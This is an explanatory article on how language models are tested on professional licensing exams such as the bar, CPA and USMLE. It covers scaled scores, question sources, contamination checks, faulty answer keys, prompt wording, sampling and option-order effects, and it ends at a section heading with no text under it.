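# Evaluating language models on professional licensing exams: prompts, repeated sampling and reported ranges

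## What a licensing exam is and what it means for a model to take one

A licensing exam is one that a person must pass to practise a regulated profession such as law, accounting, medicine or engineering. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it can use what it has learned to answer exam questions. Researchers and AI companies give licensing exams to language models and often report the result simply as a pass. A pass has a settled meaning for a person, but its meaning for a model depends on choices made by the people running the test.

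### What the exams certify

Licensing exams test whether candidates meet a minimum standard. Drawing on the testing profession's joint standards, McKinley and Donahue (2023) write in the magazine of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) that people who pass should have enough knowledge and skill for safe, unsupervised, entry-level practice. To decide what belongs in the exam, test makers survey newly licensed practitioners about the tasks they do, how often they do them and how much each one matters. The exam then covers a sample of this work. McKinley and Donahue acknowledge that it leaves out a lot. A lawyer's professional network may matter a great deal to a career, but no exam could test it fairly. Other skills show best under one-to-one supervision, which costs too much to arrange for every candidate.

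The exam is also only one of several requirements for a license. A typical US bar candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, including three at law school, before taking it.

Each US state or territory licenses its own lawyers, and most use bar exam material from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The early studies of language models used the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which is scored on a 400-point scale. Half of the score comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions over six hours, according to NCBE's *About the MBE*. Essays count for 30% and a performance test for 20%, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. In the performance test, candidates draft a legal analysis from a file of case documents and legal sources. Each jurisdiction chooses its own passing score, so the same total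 can pass in one and fail in another. NCBE lists passing scores of 260 for Minnesota, 266 for New York and 270 for Texas.

The NextGen UBE is now replacing this exam. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed its first sitting, and 52 jurisdictions are due to adopt it by July 2028, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). It has a new scale, from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* says that candidates get one overall score, with no separate result for multiple choice. There will therefore be no official human score on the new exam to compare with a model's score on multiple-choice questions alone.

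**The CPA exam.** The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) produces the exam for certified public accountants. *The new CPA Exam, two years in* (McDonough, 2026) describes the version in use since January 2024. It has three core sections (auditing, financial accounting, and taxation and regulation) and one specialist section that the candidate chooses. Each section lasts four hours and mixes multiple-choice questions with simulations, in which the candidate works through the documents and data of a realistic job. Candidates need at least 75 on every section. In Virginia, they must pass all four within 30 months (Virginia Board of Accountancy, *What is the CPA Exam?*), but the time limit varies by state. A score of 75 represents the knowledge and skills "needed to protect the public interest" (Elkins, 2018, *Receiving Your CPA Exam Score(s)*). The early tests of language models predate the redesign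 and follow the older exam, which had four fixed sections.

US state medical boards license doctors using results from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The USMLE consists of three exams, called Steps, taken at different points in medical training. Step 1 results have been reported only as pass or fail since January 2022. Step 3 includes simulated cases as well as questions.

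Live exam questions are confidential, so a question that researchers wrote themselves has to serve as an example. Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues (2023), in *GPT as Knowledge Worker*, drafted 208 multiple-choice questions in the style of the CPA exam. One of them, reworded, goes like this:

Which kind of contract is enforceable with nothing in writing?

- (A) A sale of goods worth $500 or more
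- (B) A promise to act as surety, meaning to answer for someone else's debt
- (C) The sale of a house
- (D) A lease of land that runs for under a year

The answer is D, and anyone who has memorised the rule can get it. MBE questions usually embed the rule in a story that mixes relevant details with others meant to distract. In an official sample, a man whose car was hit at a railway crossing is suing the railroad, and the candidate must decide whether a neighbour who was not there that day may testify that the train always sounds its whistle.

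### Correct rates, scores and pass rates

The correct rate is the share of questions answered correctly, so a candidate who answers 120 of 200 questions correctly has a correct rate of 60%. An exam form is the set of questions used at one sitting, and some forms are harder than others. A scaled score adjusts for that difference so that results from different forms are comparable. The cut score is the lowest scaled score that passes, and the pass rate is the share of a group of human candidates who reach it. A percentile is the share of a reference group, the human candidates chosen for comparison, who scored lower.

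People easily confuse scaled scores, correct rates and pass rates, partly because so many of them fall between 40 and 100. The passing score of 75 on a CPA section is a scaled score, and McDonough warns that it does not mean 75% correct. On the medical exam, candidates need to answer roughly 60% of questions correctly to pass, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, though the rate varies by Step and by form. On the bar exam, the average candidate answers 68% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, according to NCBE figures in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), yet about four in five candidates pass the whole exam on their first attempt.

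None of the three exams limits passes to a fixed share of candidates. USMLE sets its standard by level of proficiency, so in principle everyone could pass. AICPA & CIMA's *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates* (2025) likewise attributes a higher pass rate to better-prepared candidates, not to an easier exam. A claim that a model passed is therefore about meeting a standard, and it needs different evidence from a claim that the model beat 90% of candidates, which compares it with other people.

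Pass rates and percentiles also depend on who takes the exam. According to USMLE's *Performance Data*, 91% of Step 1 examinees from US medical schools passed in 2025, compared with 72% of those from schools elsewhere, though both groups faced the same standard. NCBE gives NextGen candidates the percentage of examinees who scored below them, and tells them not to compare that figure between sittings because a different group takes the exam each time.

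### How a model answers a question

When researchers write that a model took the bar exam, they usually mean that they obtained a set of questions, sent them to the model as text and checked its replies against an answer key. The text sent to the model is called the prompt. Bommarito and Katz bought a practice exam from NCBE and used software to extract each question with its four options and to find the chosen letter in each reply.

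The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. Software then draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the reply is complete.

Suppose a model is told to answer the contract question with one letter, and it assigns a probability of 60% to D, the correct answer, 25% to A, 10% to B and 5% to C (these figures are invented). D is the most likely reply, but a researcher who asks the question a hundred times will get a wrong answer about forty times, even though the model and the question stay the same.

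Temperature controls how strongly this sampling favours the model's most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises D to about 83% and lowers A to about 14%. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so in principle the reply is the same every time, although companies that run a model for many users at once do not always reproduce a reply exactly. A low temperature makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the model had put its 60% on A, lowering the temperature would have made it wrong more often.

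Many current models also write out their working before they answer, sometimes at great length, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. This makes the final answer more subject to chance, because a different token early in the working can lead to a different letter at the end.

The prompt also matters. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples first, so the contract question might follow three other questions with their answers. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, few-shot prompting doesn't change the model. Bommarito and Katz used zero-shot prompts, as did Bommarito and colleagues in the CPA study, but even zero-shot prompts can vary in many ways. Researchers can ask for one letter, a letter with an explanation, or the best three choices in order. They can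 also tell the model to imagine that it is an accountant or the person designing the exam.

A setting is one combination of prompt, temperature and other parameters. A run is one pass of a model through all the questions under one setting, and a sweep is a set of runs that varies the setting systematically. In the CPA study, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with ten prompts, three temperatures and two values of a further parameter, which makes 60 settings. They did three runs of each, so GPT-3.5 went through the 208 questions 180 times and gave 37,440 answers. A candidate who sits an exam once gets one score, whereas this sweep produced 180, ranging from 50.0% to 57.6% correct.

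### From half right to nearly all right

Before 2022, systems built to take bar exams had mixed results, even with a good deal of exam-specific training. In December 2022 GPT-3.5, with no such training, scored 50.3% on a full MBE practice exam under the best prompt and parameters that Bommarito and Katz found, where guessing would give 25%. In March 2023 the ABA Journal reported a score of 75.7% for its successor, GPT-4, above the human average of 68%. By 2026 the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on some health exams. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave models from late 2025 the January 2026 Spanish exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, and the best model answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly in a single run. The Spanish exams test different subjects from the MBE and select people for specialty training rather than grant a licence, so their scores are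 not directly comparable with the MBE scores, but the overall trend is clearly upward.

GPT-3.5 got half the bar exam questions right, which was not enough to pass. Three months later, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) announced a pass, and the ABA Journal reported that GPT-4 was approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers. The study behind these reports, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), tested the model on the essays and the performance test as well as the multiple-choice questions. Many other claims rest on multiple choice alone, which on the bar exam is half of what a human candidate has to do. A reader can't learn from "passed" or "90th percentile" how many times the researchers tried, which run they reported, which questions they used, or who the other test-takers were.

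## Choosing the questions and checking whether the model has seen them

Live exam questions are confidential, so anyone testing a model has to find a substitute. The four main sources are past papers that examiners have released, practice exams that publishers sell, questions that the researchers write themselves, and an exam that candidates first sat after the model's training ended. The choice determines how closely the test resembles the real exam and how likely the model is to have read the questions or answers during training, a problem called contamination.

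### Four sources of questions

Past official exam papers are the most realistic source of questions, because the examiners wrote them and real candidates sat them. They are also the most likely to be in a model's training data, because teachers and websites copy them and discuss their answers, and AI companies train models on text from the web. Laws, tax rules and treatment guidelines also change, so an answer that was right when the examiners wrote the key may be wrong today.

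Practice exams cost money, which keeps some of them off the open web. Bommarito and Katz bought theirs from NCBE, which also writes the real questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a mixture of recent official exams and commercial practice exams. Commercial publishers imitate the official questions, so theirs may be easier or harder. Paid questions can also end up in training data. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a study product for doctors, and 18.5% of its 1,080 questions were in the model's training data.

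Questions that researchers write themselves can't be in the training data of a model that already exists. But no human candidates have taken them, so nobody knows how hard they are, and there is no cut score or average to compare the model's score with. Once the researchers publish the questions, later models can also train on them. Bommarito and colleagues posted their 208 CPA questions online in January 2023, which let others check the study but means that later models may have trained on them.

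An exam that candidates sat after the model's training ended is both realistic and new. The Spanish health exams of January 2026, which García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón gave to models from late 2025, come close to this ideal. The method depends on examiners publishing their questions soon after the exam, which the bodies behind the US bar, CPA and medical exams do not do. Each generation of models also needs a newer exam, because it may have trained on the previous one. Even a new exam is rarely entirely new, since examiners return to the same topics and sometimes reuse questions.

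### Two versions of the CPA exam

The CPA study used two of these sources, and the results were so different that they might have come from different models.

For the first set, Bommarito and colleagues transcribed a sample exam from AICPA's website on January 3, 2023. They chose the Regulation section, which covers tax and business law, because it had the most balanced mix of calculation and other reasoning. Of its 40 questions, 15 were multiple choice with four to six options each, one asked the candidate to look something up in official guidance, and 24 asked for an amount of money. One of these 24 lists several items, including a $6,000 loss on a sale, a $10,000 contribution of capital and a $3,000 write-off, and the candidate has to decide which items count before calculating a taxpayer's adjusted gross income.

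The researchers expected GPT-3.5 to do badly at calculation, so they wrote a second set of questions that required none. They chose tasks from the Blueprints, AICPA's published list of what the exam covers, at the two lower skill levels: remembering and understanding, and applying knowledge. The lead author, who is a CPA, wrote at least one question for each task, then added more until every section of the exam had at least 50. The final set had 208 questions, each with four options.

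| Question set | Type of question | Number | Correct rate from guessing | GPT-3.5's correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA sample exam | Calculated amount | 24 | about 0% | 5.7–9.4% |
| AICPA sample exam | Multiple choice | 15 | 22.7% | 22.3–28.1% |
| AICPA sample exam | Research | 1 | about 0% | 0% |
| Written for the study | Multiple choice | 208 | 25% | 50.0–57.6% |

The ranges cover the prompts and settings the researchers tried. GPT-3.5 usually got one, two or three of the 24 amounts right. It answered 14.4% of the whole sample exam correctly, compared with 57.6% in its best run on the questions without calculation.

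Calculation probably explains most of that gap but not all of it. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing even on the sample exam's multiple-choice questions, many of which also needed arithmetic. But the sample exam also has questions that ask for an amount, and a model that guesses gets almost none of those right, compared with a quarter of the four-option questions. The sample exam also includes tasks at higher levels of skill, which the second set deliberately leaves out.

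Newer models calculate far better than GPT-3.5 did, but leaving out a question type can still distort the overall score. If half of an exam's questions asked for an amount and half were multiple choice, a model that got 8% of the first half and 55% of the second right would score about 32% overall. Dropping the questions that ask for an amount would raise the score to 55% without any change in the model. Bommarito and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to find out whether GPT-3.5 would pass, and they published both results. A headline that quoted only the 57.6% would be misleading, because the exam accountants take also includes the other type of question.

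Even the transcribed set of 40 questions differs from the real CPA exam, because its questions are fixed. The exam was adaptive at the time, meaning that a candidate's earlier answers affected which questions came later.

### Images, tables and trial questions

Converting an exam to text can remove information that candidates need. Tables are relatively easy to preserve. Bommarito and colleagues retyped theirs in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks rows and columns with symbols, without losing anything essential.

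Questions with images are harder to handle. When OpenAI tested text-only models on multiple-choice questions, its researchers replaced each diagram with a tag that marked its place and gave a meaningless filename. GPT-3.5 and similar models had to answer without the diagram, so OpenAI treats their scores as a lower bound. For written-answer questions, the researchers described each image in words, "as objectively as possible". A description supplies information the model would otherwise lack but may do some of the candidate's work, because somebody who writes that a line on a chart levels off after 1990 has already read the chart. Researchers could also drop every question with an image, but that leaves a different exam, as dropping the amounts did for the CPA. Whichever option they choose, they should report how many questions it affected.

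Exam questions sometimes lose their images without anyone noticing. MedQA, a widely used collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, includes one about a 60-year-old man with a rare skin condition that steroids have not helped. The diagnosis depended on a photograph of the skin that came with the original question but is missing from MedQA. Medical students who checked the questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), a test built from the hardest questions in several medical collections, flagged this one as faulty. Without the photograph, a model can pick the right option only by guessing, by knowing which diagnoses examiners often ask about, or by having seen the question before.

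Only 175 of the MBE's 200 questions count towards a candidate's score. The other 25 are trial questions that NCBE is testing for future exams, and candidates don't know which they are. If researchers also didn't know, a model that answered 150 questions correctly would have a correct rate of 75%, but its rate on the questions that count could in principle be anywhere from 71% to 86%, though it would probably be close to 75%. More importantly, trials let examiners find bad questions, such as one with two defensible answers or one that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones. Questions that researchers write for a study don't go through such a trial.

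### Searching the training data

A company that trains a model can look for exam questions in its own training data. OpenAI did this for every exam in the GPT-4 report, and an appendix sets out the method:

1. Delete all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and from the training text, so that only letters and digits remain.
2. Pick three stretches of 50 characters at random from each question. If the question is shorter than that, use all of it.
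3. Search the training text for each stretch. If any of the three appears, count the question as contaminated.
4. Set the contaminated questions aside, score the model on the rest, and report whichever is lower, this score or the score on the full exam.

The search found no matches for the bar exam. At the other extreme, it matched 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. GPT-4 did worse on the matched questions, although one would expect it to do better on questions it had seen. It answered 25 of the 39 correctly (64%), compared with 51 of the other 61 (84%). Removing the matched questions raised its estimated LSAT score from 163 to 169, and OpenAI reported the lower score.

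The matched questions were probably harder to begin with, since reading a question in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at it. This kind of comparison is weak because the two groups contain different questions, so a gap in scores may have nothing to do with exposure. Small groups make the comparison even less reliable. On the multiple-choice part of a high-school exam in English literature, GPT-4 scored 76% on the matched questions and 60% on the unmatched ones, but only ten questions were unmatched, too few to show a benefit from exposure. The medical self-assessment questions are a better guide because there were so many of them. GPT-4 got 73% of the 200 matched questions right and 75% of the rest.

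OpenAI concluded from the whole set of exams that contamination had little effect on the results, because the differences were generally small and went in both directions. This seems fair for exact copies, but the search can't support much more than that, because it misses questions whose wording has changed even slightly. The contract question from the CPA study, for example, asks which type "does not require a written element in order to be enforceable". Without spaces, the full question is 85 letters long, and every stretch of 50 letters includes the word "require", so the search would miss a copy on a website that used "need" instead. It would also miss a full paraphrase, a translation or a lecture on the same point.

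These misses also distort the rescoring. If the unmatched group still contains questions that appeared in the training data in different wording, the model's score on that group is too high, and the comparison understates how much exposure helped.

The method can also count too many questions as seen. OpenAI searched for the text of the questions and ignored the answers, so a match may mean only that the model had read a passage the exam quotes. The search covered only the data for pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. OpenAI did not check the much smaller data for later training because it thought that data was unlikely to contain any particular question.

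Outside researchers usually have no access to the training data, but they can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it continues word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the question, but a failure proves little because a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to recite it. Researchers can also compare scores on exams from before and after the end of training, although the newer exam may simply be harder or easier.

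A model with web access can also find a question online during the test. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes how Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini models, used web search to answer MedQA questions. The system answered each question several times. When the answers disagreed too much, it wrote three search queries, added the results to the prompt and tried again, for up to four rounds. Looking things up is reasonable in medical practice, but a search for the details of a published exam question can return the question itself and its answer. A test that allows search therefore needs to block sites that carry the questions or use an exam whose answers are not yet online.

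### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, which make a model's correct rate less accurate. The medical students who worked on *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* found a question that asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key gives the ninth, so a model that correctly answers the fifth is marked wrong.

Plain errors like this are the easy cases. Often the answer key gives only one of two defensible answers, or an answer that was right when written but is now out of date. Bommarito and colleagues give an example from their own auditing questions. It asks which disclosures a company must make, and an experienced accountant might say that the answer depends on how much detail the word "rollforward" implies.

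Google asked board-certified primary care doctors in the US to relabel the 1,273 MedQA test questions. The doctors looked for missing information such as figures, errors in the answer key, and questions with more than one possible correct answer, so that the researchers could distinguish the model's mistakes from flaws in the test.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of expert-checked answers for research on supervising AI, includes 319 MedQA questions, most of which an earlier version of GPT-4 had got wrong according to the MedQA answer key. Two clinicians answered each question; they could see the model's answer but not the key. They agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither chose the keyed answer.

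On the hardest questions, then, a mismatch with the key is weak evidence that a model is wrong. The 97 keys are not necessarily all wrong, though. These questions were unusually hard, so both clinicians may have been mistaken, or the model's answer may have swayed them. Most of the second group of clinicians had also trained in the UK, where practice sometimes differs from what a US exam expects.

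By November 2026 models were good enough to check answer keys. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in models of different sizes, used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the keys of 612 exam questions. The model answered each question before judging its key and was not shown other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined all 136 objections, and 125 held up.

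The researchers chose most of the 612 questions because models disagreed about them or got them wrong, so the results don't show that a fifth of all medical exam questions are faulty. They are more useful as a guide to where faults occur. All twelve models tested had missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of those, at least eight models had chosen the same answer, and the audit upheld an objection to the key on 59 of the 94. By subtraction, at most six objections can have concerned the 60 audited questions that every model had answered correctly. When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the first thing to check is the key.

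The auditor was also a language model and may share the other models' mistakes, so the researchers have released the disputed questions for clinicians to review. Most of the faults it found were also matters of judgement. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the auditor upheld 60 objections. In only four of these was the answer key wrong, and in two it was out of date. In the other 54, the question was ambiguous or flawed, or another answer was just as good.

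Faulty keys can be used to test for contamination. A model that had memorised the published answers would tend to give the keyed answer even where it was wrong. None of the twelve models did so on the 59 questions above. This suggests they worked out those answers, although a model could also have memorised the key and still given a different answer.

### What a perfect score on MedQA can mean

In September 2026 OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search engine for doctors, announced that its Darwin model had answered every MedQA question correctly. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, called it the first 100%. The company had also announced a score of 100% on the medical licensing exam itself in 2025, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Since the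 live exam is confidential, that score must be for sample or practice questions.

According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin got all 660 questions right in 2026, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The usual set has 1,273 test questions, which Google's doctors relabelled, so 660 is about half of it, and how the 660 were chosen matters a great deal.

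Suppose that 2% of the 660 answer keys, or about 13, were wrong. A model with perfect medical knowledge would then score 98%, and to reach 100% it would have to give the key's wrong answer to all 13 questions. So if the set still contains wrong keys, a perfect score suggests that the model has learned the key as well as the medicine. If somebody removed the faulty questions first, 100% is believable for a very strong model, but it isn't comparable with scores on the full set. The other three models' scores of over 99% would fit either a cleaned set or a set whose answers all four models had learned.

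A third explanation is possible when questions are ambiguous. A model that has practised on many questions of this type can learn which of two defensible answers an examiner would prefer, as students do. MedQA comes with its own training questions, and Google trained Med-Gemini on them. This exam-taking skill isn't cheating, but it is of little use to patients.

OpenEvidence describes MedQA as "fully-independent", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The company did not write the test, but the questions have been public since 2021 and could still be in a model's training data. Telling the explanations apart would require the list of 660 questions, the rule for choosing them, a doctor's review of the answer keys, and Darwin's score on an exam written after its training.

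Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence of which model is best. On 660 questions, 99.7% means two misses and 99.1% means six. Darwin leads Claude Fable 5 by two questions, and a couple of disputed answer keys could account for that lead.

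## Writing the prompt and reading the answer

Once researchers have their questions, they have to write the prompt text around each one and decide how to grade the replies. Either choice can change a score by several points.

### The parts of a prompt

The contract question from the CPA study can go to a model in a bare form:

> Please answer the following question. Which kind of contract is enforceable with nothing in writing? (A) A sale of goods worth $500 or more. (B) A promise to act as surety. (C) The sale of a house. (D) A lease of land that runs for under a year.

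A tailored version keeps the question and options and surrounds them with instructions:

> You are an experienced accountant taking the Regulation section of the US CPA exam. Each question has exactly one correct answer. [Question and options.] First explain which rule applies to each option. Finish with a line that contains only the word "Answer", a colon and the letter you choose.

The opening gives the model a role and the context of the exam. Context can affect which answer is right, because the rules on written contracts differ between countries and mentioning a US exam establishes which ones apply. Asking for reasons lets the model work through the problem before it chooses a letter. If the prompt asks for the letter first, the explanation comes too late to help a model that does no other reasoning. The last instruction helps the researcher's software find the letter.

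Both versions are zero-shot, and published studies use the label just as broadly. *Large Language Models Evaluation of Medical Licensing Examination* applies it to a prompt that told each model it was sitting the Chinese exam and should rely on current medical knowledge and guidelines. *Enhancing medical education with AI*, a comparison of models on radiology questions, also used a single zero-shot prompt and presents the scores as a baseline, not as the best the models can do.

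The formatting instruction in a prompt can bias the answers. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, examined an earlier prompt that included a sample answer to show the layout. The models chose the sample's letter more often than it was correct, and the order in which the instructions listed the letters may also have affected their choices. The researchers switched to a simpler instruction and, where they could, restricted the output to the permitted letters. The restriction did not always work. When asked to list the numbers of the correct statements, some models ran the digits together into long numbers that matched none of the statements.

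### What a tailored prompt was worth to GPT-4

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez first repeated the multiple-choice part of the GPT-4 bar study. Both of that study's prompts told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices, and one also asked for a justification with legal authority. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over 50 runs, almost the same as the original 75.7%, and the choice of prompt made no detectable difference.

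Martínez suspected that the prompts were too similar to show an effect, so he compared two extremes. The bare prompt consisted of "Please answer the following question", the question and its options. The tailored prompt used the best-performing combination from the repeat runs and added several example bar questions with sample answers and explanations. Over five runs of each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 averaged 70.9% with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the tailored one, a difference of about 17 questions on a 200-question exam. The 95% confidence intervals for these averages, 68.1% to 73.7% and 77.1% to 82.1%, do not overlap.

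The gap of 8.6 points reflects more than wording, because the tailored prompt also includes worked examples, which make it few-shot. The earlier runs, whose prompts had exam context and a set format but no worked examples, averaged 75.6%. That is 4.7 points above the bare prompt and 3.9 below the tailored one, so perhaps roughly half of the gain came from context and format and half from the examples. This probably overstates the effect of the examples a little, since Martínez started from the best of ten combinations, and part of that combination's lead may have been luck.

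### Where zero-shot ends

A study in the Review of Accounting Studies tested ChatGPT with help added one step at a time. The researchers used multiple-choice practice questions without images for four credentials: the CPA, the certificates for management accountants and internal auditors, and the credential for enrolled agents, who represent US taxpayers. The two middle rows of this table are calculated from the gains they report.

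| What the researchers used | Average correct rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no worked examples | 53.1% |
| GPT-4, no worked examples | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 with ten worked examples | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 with ten worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, a calculator and web search | 85.1% |

Only the first two rows are zero-shot. In the third, the model still answers from its training and the prompt. The last row is for an assisted system, in which the model can use a calculator or look up a rule. The newer model accounts for 16.5 of the 32 points between the first and last figures, though a reader who saw only those two figures might credit it with all 32.

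The final step also changed two things at once, because its prompt both allowed tools and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gain was much larger on questions that require applying knowledge than on those that test memory, which fits the researchers' view that the calculator produced much of the gain. The effect of web search is harder to interpret, because some of the enrolled-agent questions came from websites that a search might have found.

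These steps are harder to separate with current models. GPT-4 worked through a problem at length mainly when instructed to. Reasoning models do so before writing the visible reply, with or without instruction, and some products also search or calculate on their own. "Zero-shot" still describes what the researcher typed, but readers can no longer infer from it how much reasoning or outside help went into the answer.

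Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested three prompts on eight reasoning models, using 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The first prompt simply asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating options, and the third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. The letter-only prompt would have left GPT-4 no room to work through a question, but these models reason before they start their reply. Turning that reasoning off changed the scores more than changing the prompt did, lowering GPT-5 to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 to 95.4%.

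A prompt can do little to improve scores so close to 100%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five models on a harder set of 300 ophthalmology questions, with three runs for each of two prompts. GPT-5 scored 69.2% with a plain request and 69.0% when told to act as an expert in ophthalmology. Gemini-3-Flash scored 83.7% and 82.8%, respectively, and none of the five models showed a significant difference. Both prompts asked for reasoning, so the results are evidence that the role makes little difference, but they don't show how the models would score without that request.

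Wording still matters for small models. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Phi-3 Mini answered a medical question correctly under three wordings and incorrectly under two. One of those two described the model as a physician taking a licensing exam. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), asking MedGemma, a medical model from Google, to think step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points.

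A short exam can make prompt wording look more important than it is. In Ku's study, a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts on the 77 questions of a single admission test. Those results alone would have favored the third prompt, but on the 1,037 questions the model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

The effect of any prompt on scores is small compared with the improvement in models. On MedQA, OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2% in 2022 when prompted with five worked examples that included the reasoning, while the best model in *From Small to Large* scored 94.7%.

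### What to fix and declare

Comparing models at their default settings is not an equal comparison, because the defaults give some models more reasoning than others. *Medmarks* (2026), which presents a collection of medical tests, evaluated the leading commercial models at their defaults, which were medium reasoning for GPT-5.1, high reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that scores obtained through an API, the connection that programmers use, do not reliably carry over to a chatbot.

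Older terms can make it unclear how a model was prompted or configured. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* gives scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for GPT-5 and three rival models on Japan's medical licensing exam, "with chain-of-thought prompting enabled". Chain-of-thought prompting means asking for step-by-step reasoning. For models that reason without being asked, the phrase could refer to a sentence in the prompt or to a setting.

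Researchers should fix the following before the scored run and publish it with the result:

- the exact model version, the date, and whether they used an API or a chatbot
- the whole prompt, including standing instructions and worked examples
- the reasoning setting and the limit on the length of the output
- any tools the model could use, and whether it used them
- whether each question began a new conversation
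- the rule for finding the answer and for scoring a reply that has none

The GPT-4 report shows why the whole prompt belongs on this list. For most multiple-choice exams, OpenAI used few-shot prompts with worked explanations, while its outside collaborators ran the bar exam with their own zero-shot prompts. Both kinds of result appear in the same table. Because OpenAI printed its template, readers can see that it introduces the new question as Problem 6 and then asks for an explanation of Problem 4, which may be only a typing error in the report.

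A prompting choice can still affect how scores compare when a paper discloses it. *Thomson* (2026) states that it used chain-of-thought prompting for its 608 bar exam questions, and that its score on another legal task is the higher of the scores from two prompt formats. Choosing the higher score gives that result an advantage over any score from a single format, but the disclosure at least lets readers allow for it.

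### Changing the order of the options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, though it shouldn't affect a candidate who knows the material. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a general test whose 57 subjects include law and medicine, and rotated the options. The flip rate, which is the share of questions where a model's choice changed in at least one rotation, was 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though these models answered 81.8% and 84.5% of the questions correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it was 54.7%.

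Those figures come from direct answers at a temperature of zero. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason first raised its correct rate by 7.3 points and lowered its flip rate by 7.2 points. Having it answer in free text first and matching the text to an option afterwards lowered its flip rate by 7.6 points but barely changed its correct rate.

Overall scores usually don't show these changes, because a model that newly misses some questions in a new order newly gets others right. Ku found that shuffling changed GPT-5's score from 98.8% to 98.7%. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed DeepSeek V3's results on medical questions by at most 0.32 points. Scores also changed little for most of the 35 models in *SurgiQ* (2026), a test of surgical knowledge.

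Scores on short tests are more sensitive to the order of the answer options. *Medmarks* ran Grok 4 three times on a small set of medical reasoning problems, shuffling the options in two of the runs, and the highest and lowest scores were 11 points apart. The gap was only 2 points when the order stayed the same, so most of the spread came from the order rather than from random sampling. Keeping the order fixed also reduced the gap from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

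A strict way to handle the problem is to give credit only for stable answers. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) tested models on 1,273 US medical licensing questions with many altered sets of options. GPT-4o scored 73% when it had to respond consistently every time, and the other models lost more than half of their correct answers. No licensing body requires this of people, so the result measures how stable a model's answers are and can't be used as an exam score.

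Shuffling the options also leaves some weaknesses in place. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. The models' accuracy stayed within about two points of their accuracy in the printed order. The clues to the answer were in the content of the options, which shuffling does not change.

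A sensible plan is to use the examiners' order for the main result and add shuffled runs as a check. The report should give the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the order changes, beside the correct rate, because a model that changes a fifth of its answers is less reliable on the subject than its score suggests.

### Finding the answer in the reply

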